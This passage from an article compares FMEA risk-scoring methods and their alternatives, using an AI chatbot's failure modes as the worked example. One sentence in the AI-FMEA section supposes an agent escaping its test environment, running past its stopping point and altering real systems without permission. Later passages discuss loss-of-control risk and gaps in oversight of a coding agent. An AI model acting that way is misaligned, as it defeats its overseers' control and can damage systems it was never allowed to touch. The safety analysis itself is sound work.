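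Most of this would not help the chatbot's safety team. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, screening job applicants and assessing credit, and a general-purpose chatbot would normally fall outside them. Even for high-risk systems, the logging articles don't require a company to link one person's sessions. A duty to report incidents also doesn't suit a harm that has no single incident. EU data protection law still applies and limits how long companies may keep personal data.

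The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, puts the EU's AI Office in charge of enforcing the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which could include an ordinary chatbot. The AI Office can now order the operator of such a system to retain any data that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it can't recover conversations that the company never stored.

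## What can replace the product

Most proposed replacements keep the worksheet and its three ratings and change only how a team combines them. Others swap the ratings for estimates of probability and harm, or drop scoring.

### Sorting by severity first

Wheeler recommends that anyone who must have an overall ranking write the ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, writes the ratings in that order as a three-digit code, and sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Occurrence then affects the order only among failures with equal severity, and detection only among failures with equal severity and occurrence. Each of the 125 combinations gets its own code, so two failures tie only if all three ratings match.

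The chatbot's ten-point ratings fit this scheme if 1 and 2 become 1, 3 and 4 become 2, and so on:

| Failure mode | Ten-point ratings (S, O, D) | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 9, 2, 4 | 512 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 6, 5, 8 | 334 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 4, 8, 6 | 243 |

The dangerous dose moves from last place to first. Relabeling the levels can't change this ranking as long as it keeps their order, because the code only compares severity with severity, occurrence with occurrence and detection with detection.

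The drawback is that one step of severity outweighs any difference in frequency or detectability. A reader of Wheeler's column asked whether 799 or 811 would be the higher risk on a longer scale. The failure coded 799 is one step less severe, but it happens very often and almost nobody can catch it, while the one coded 811 hardly ever happens and is easy to catch. If each step on each scale were worth a factor of 10, the risk coded 799 would be 10^15 times as large. Another reader had seen the same problem in groups that considered only how severe a fall would be. They kept assigning resources to work at 1,000 feet, even if that work was under control and work at 10 feet was causing 60 incidents a month.

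Cumulative harm makes the code even less stable. Dependence has a severity of 1, 6 or 9, depending on whether the team counts messages, users or the whole population. Its code is then 155, 334 or 554, which ranks it last, second or first.

Detection is only the final tie-breaker, so better logging would almost never change the order. That suits a company with patchy records, but it also means that a failure rarely gets extra priority for being hard to detect.

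### Looking up the priority in a table

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with an Action Priority. The team looks up its three ratings in a table to get a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must act or document why the existing controls are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, both are optional.

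The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares two failures with an RPN of 120. One threatens lives and is easy to detect (10, 6, 2), and the other has a barely noticeable effect and is very hard to detect (2, 6, 10). The table gives the first a high priority and the second a low one.

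The chatbot's failures come out less intuitively:

| Failure mode | Severity band | Occurrence band | Detection band | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 4–6 | 8–10 | 5–6 | High |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 4–6 | 4–5 | 7–10 | Medium |
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 9–10 | 2–3 | 2–4 | Low |

Although the Action Priority table is designed to emphasize severity, it gives the potentially fatal advice the lowest priority because of the detection rating. With the same severity and occurrence, a detection rating of 5 or 6 would make the priority medium, and 7 or more would make it high. If detection counts only when someone catches the advice before the user acts on it, the rating is 10 and the priority is high. For rare, severe failures, the Action Priority therefore still depends heavily on what the company checks and when.

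An occurrence rating of 1 gives a low priority whatever the other ratings are. Under the occurrence table that Brennan reproduces, fatal advice that a busy chatbot gives 50 times a day could be rated 1 and so get a low priority.

Barsalou tested whether Action Priority would reduce the number of actions teams have to take. He simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. By comparison, 3,199 had a high Action Priority and just over 5,250 had a high or medium one. The high and medium total was not significantly different from the number that met the RPN threshold.

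The significance test was unnecessary because there are only 1,000 possible combinations to count. In Barsalou's version of the table, 322 are high priority, 210 medium and 468 low, while 513 have an RPN of at least 100. A team that acts on high and medium priorities therefore has 532 combinations to deal with, slightly more than the 513 it would have with an RPN cutoff of 100.

The bigger change is in which failures need action. In the simulation, 625 combinations had an RPN of at least 100 but a low Action Priority, and 249 had an RPN below 100 but a high Action Priority. These counts treat every combination as equally common, which Barsalou acknowledges is not true of real worksheets. They also don't measure how much harm either method prevents.

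Looking up a priority in a table avoids multiplying ordinal ratings, but as with any risk matrix, changing one rating by a single point can change the priority. This is true of all three of the chatbot's failures. The dose's priority becomes medium if its detection rating rises by one point, the priority of false beliefs becomes medium if their occurrence rating falls by one point, and the priority of dependence becomes high if its severity rating rises by one point.

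### Methods that keep the ratings ordinal

Franceschini and Galetto also avoid multiplication, but they let the team decide how much each scale matters. The team gives severity, occurrence and detection an importance from 1 to 10. The method reverses each importance by subtracting it from 11, and then takes the larger of the reversed importance and the failure's rating on that scale. The lowest of the three results is the failure's risk priority code:

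code = min over the three scales of max(11 − importance, rating)

If a scale has an importance of 1, its result is always 10, so it can never pull the code down. If its importance is 10, its result is simply the rating. With importances of 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the chatbot's codes are:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
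| Emotional dependence built up over months | max(1, 6) = 6 | max(3, 5) = 5 | max(5, 8) = 8 | 5 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | max(1, 4) = 4 | max(3, 8) = 8 | max(5, 6) = 6 | 4 |
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | max(1, 9) = 9 | max(3, 2) = 3 | max(5, 4) = 5 | 3 |

The order is the same as with the RPN, even though severity now matters most. The dose ranks last because it is rare and the method uses the lowest result.

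Franceschini and Galetto suggest another rule. For each scale, find the smaller of the scale's importance and the failure's rating; the score is the largest of the three results. With the same importances, the dose scores 9, false beliefs 8 and dependence 6, which reverses the whole ranking.

The ranking depends heavily on the importances. In the paper's own example, each of four failures in the design of a cooling fan comes first under one of four sets of importances. The paper treats this as flexibility. Choosing importances does at least force a team to state its priorities openly, but the team can justify its ranking only if it can justify those choices.

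The method also assumes that levels match across the three scales, an assumption Franceschini and Galetto criticize in the RPN. Without it, comparing a severity of 6 with an occurrence of 5 makes no sense. Relabeling the severity levels alone can change the order of the codes.

Fuzzy methods let a rating belong partly to two categories, so an occurrence rating of 5 might count as mostly "low" and partly "medium". The team writes rules for combining the categories, and software usually turns the result back into a number. This softens the jumps between levels, but someone must choose the categories and rules, and Franceschini and Galetto consider the earlier fuzzy methods too complex for many designers. Multi-criteria methods such as TOPSIS need weights, and some treat ordinal ratings as quantities again. The chatbot's worksheet has neither rules nor weights, so these methods can't rank its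 failures without further judgments.

### Expected loss with a range

An expected loss calculated from single best guesses doesn't show how uncertain those guesses are. The table below repeats the best guesses from the earlier comparison of expected losses and adds invented ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The range for false beliefs is narrow because the team can estimate their frequency from a sample of conversations. The range for dependence is wide because both its frequency and its harm are uncertain.

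| Failure mode | Best guess | 90% range | Average over the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 0.0016 | 0.00005 to 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.004 |

The averages come from a lognormal distribution, in which the true figure is as likely to be ten times the best guess as a tenth of it. They are higher than the best guesses because an underestimate by a factor of ten adds far more harm than an overestimate by the same factor removes. Dependence was last by best guess but is second on average, only because the team knows so little about it. False beliefs also have about a one-in-four chance of doing more harm than the dose. The team can see from the ranges, but not from an RPN of 240, that measuring dependence would be worth the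 effort.

Pan and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average based only on typical cases would be far too low.

#### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to break a possible accident into steps and estimate how likely each step is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned the method into a workbook for AI systems. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, means of access and possible areas of impact. For each one, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, and then estimate the probability of the whole chain. A simple case of misuse would be

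P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, the lowest of which is below one in a trillion. They place the harm in one of six severity bands, using reference points such as deaths and economic damage. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

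The likelihood covers a fixed period rather than a single conversation, which would help the chatbot's team. With 100 million conversations a day, all three failures would get the top likelihood band, so the ranking would depend on the total harm each one does. This suits harm spread over many people or interactions, and the workbook lists "accrual", in which small harms add up to a large one, as one of the ways a risk can grow. But the assessors still need an estimate of how much harm dependence does, which the workbook can't supply.

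The final step loses some of this information. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which can reintroduce the errors Cox found in risk matrices. Keeping the highest estimate guards against complacency, but a team that always does so will tend to overstate the risks its members disagree about most. The workbook was an early version in initial user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues do not report whether separate teams reach similar results with it.

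It may be too early to quantify some AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores can compress uncertainty and look more precise than they are, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered quantifying the risk that people lose the ability to constrain or halt AI systems. They decided against it because there is no established way to divide such a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined models are to cause it.

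#### Incidents without exposure

Pan and colleagues show how much exposure matters with self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, usually without a crash:

| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
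| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high.

AI incident reports rarely record exposure, so Pan and colleagues use them to identify causes but not to calculate rates. They want operators of AI agents to log exposure, the system's version, and the severity of each failure. A chatbot company already knows how many conversations it handles, but to calculate a rate for dependence, it would also need to know how many people it serves and for how long.

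### Keeping the map without the score

Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber reviewed the evidence from hospitals in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?* (2012) and recommended against using FMEA's numerical scores to set priorities. They found the scores neither reliable nor valid, and the analysis very time-consuming. But they saw value in having people from different professions map a process together, and called for research on how to turn the map into a plan of action.

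The chatbot's team could map how a dangerous dose reaches a user and what might stop it, and do the same for dependence. The maps would show that a filter could catch the dose in a single reply, while finding dependence requires linked sessions. They wouldn't show which failure to fix first. Without a score, the team would have to settle that by debate, and a manager reading the worksheet later might not be able to tell why the team put one failure first.

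The AI-FMEA by Pan and colleagues, which has no ratings, gives such a map more structure. It sorts failures by whether they arise in a technical component, the agent's loop of planning and acting, the agent's conduct, or the network of agents and people around it. One incident can involve all four. In a security test, for example, an agent might find a way out of the test environment, continue past the point where it should stop, and change real systems without permission, while nobody supervises the test properly. Each of these problems needs a different control.

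The dose fits the table's row on hallucination, which lists missing citations as a warning sign and source checks as a control. None of the twelve rows covers agreement with false beliefs or emotional dependence, so the chatbot's team would have to add both. Pan and colleagues also want operators to document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the old version may no longer hold. This would help keep occurrence estimates current, which a new formula can't do.

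### Looking for unsafe interactions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid rather than from parts that might fail. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. They then ask how each action could be unsafe, and what could cause that. One action in the chatbot's system is the company stepping in when a user becomes dependent:

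| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The company can't link sessions, so it never notices the user |
| Someone takes it wrongly | The company restricts a user who is not dependent |
| It comes too early or too late | The company steps in after the user has withdrawn from friends |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The company offers help for a week and then drops it |

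STPA treats missing feedback as a possible cause of harm, so poor logging becomes a finding to act on instead of a detection score. It also doesn't require failures to be discrete events that can be counted. But it doesn't rank its findings, so a company with more problems than it can fix still has to choose which ones to fix.

The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 saw FMEA and STPA as complementary. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider interactions between people and a model, and they liked that STPA began with the people who might be harmed. They also expected STPA to take more training and coordination, and some wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. Several doubted that either method would work for a model that has no defined use.

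*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) provided some of that evidence a year later by applying both methods to software that generates images from text, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 industry experts. It used each method to examine how developers prepare the training data, how the model works with other models in a product, and how an artist uses the result. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Both methods uncovered social and ethical risks without being modified. But the same person led all six analyses, so what she learned from one could have influenced the next, and the trial can't show which method finds more risks.

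Two later papers also favor STPA, though neither compares it directly with FMEA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA for AI and tried it in three case studies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a complement to existing safety measures.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods on an imaginary but typical AI company whose staff use an AI coding agent. They did not use FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. They found that the public documents on which they based the company named someone who could temporarily expand the agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. An FMEA team might overlook this gap because no component has failed.

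They also found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually wear down safeguards, with no single event setting off the harm. Emotional dependence develops more like this than like a burst hose. But they expect other analysts to draw the system differently and find different hazards, so STPA removes disagreement over scores but not over what belongs on the list.

### The case for keeping the RPN

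The RPN's defenders can point out that it takes almost no work to calculate once a team has its ratings. Many engineers already know it, and some customers insist on it. One of Wheeler's readers said that leaders "tend to want to see a ranking of some sort". An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, and to fill in the ratings, a team has to consider every row, including the dull ones. The practitioners in the 2022 interviews also wanted any new method to be simple enough for people from different backgrounds to use.

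Speed is a good reason to choose the risk priority number over a full probabilistic assessment, but not over Wheeler's code or the Action Priority, which use the same three ratings and take just as little time. Both would also make the team consider every row. Multiplying the ratings saves little time in any case, because most of the work is in describing the failures and agreeing on the ratings.

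For AI, the RPN has one advantage over Wheeler's code. It gives weight to failures that are common or hard to detect, so a cumulative harm of moderate severity isn't automatically ranked below every rare disaster. A team can also use it to compare the same rows under different controls, as the proton-therapy centers did with their three checks. Neither ranking failures nor comparing controls in this way requires a threshold.

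The table below sets the methods against the five problems. "Remains" means that the method does little or nothing about the problem.

| Method | Ordinal arithmetic | Wrong order | Rater disagreement | Cumulative harm | Dependence on logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Three-digit code | Solved | Remains, because severity outweighs everything | Remains, especially for severity | Worse, because the unit can decide the rank | Nearly gone, but so is priority for hidden failures |
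| Action Priority | Solved | Remains at the edges of the table | Smaller within bands, larger at edges | Remains | Remains, especially for rare, severe failures |
| Franceschini and Galetto's method | Solved if levels match across scales | Remains, and varies with the importances | Remains | Remains | Adjustable through the importance of detection |
| Fuzzy and multi-criteria methods | Often remains | Remains, and varies with rules or weights | Partly softened | Remains | Remains |
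| Expected loss with a range | Solved | Solved if the estimates are good | Remains, but the range can show it | Solved if the team can measure the harm | Remains, because rates need records |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Solved | Reduced, but the final matrix can cause errors | Discussed and recorded, with little evidence of agreement | Partly solved by counting total harm | Remains |
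| Mapping without scores | Solved | No ranking | Remains in what teams list | Can describe it, but not size it | Visible on the map, but not solved |
| STPA | Solved | No ranking | Remains in how analysts draw the system | Can describe it without a single event | Missing feedback becomes a finding |
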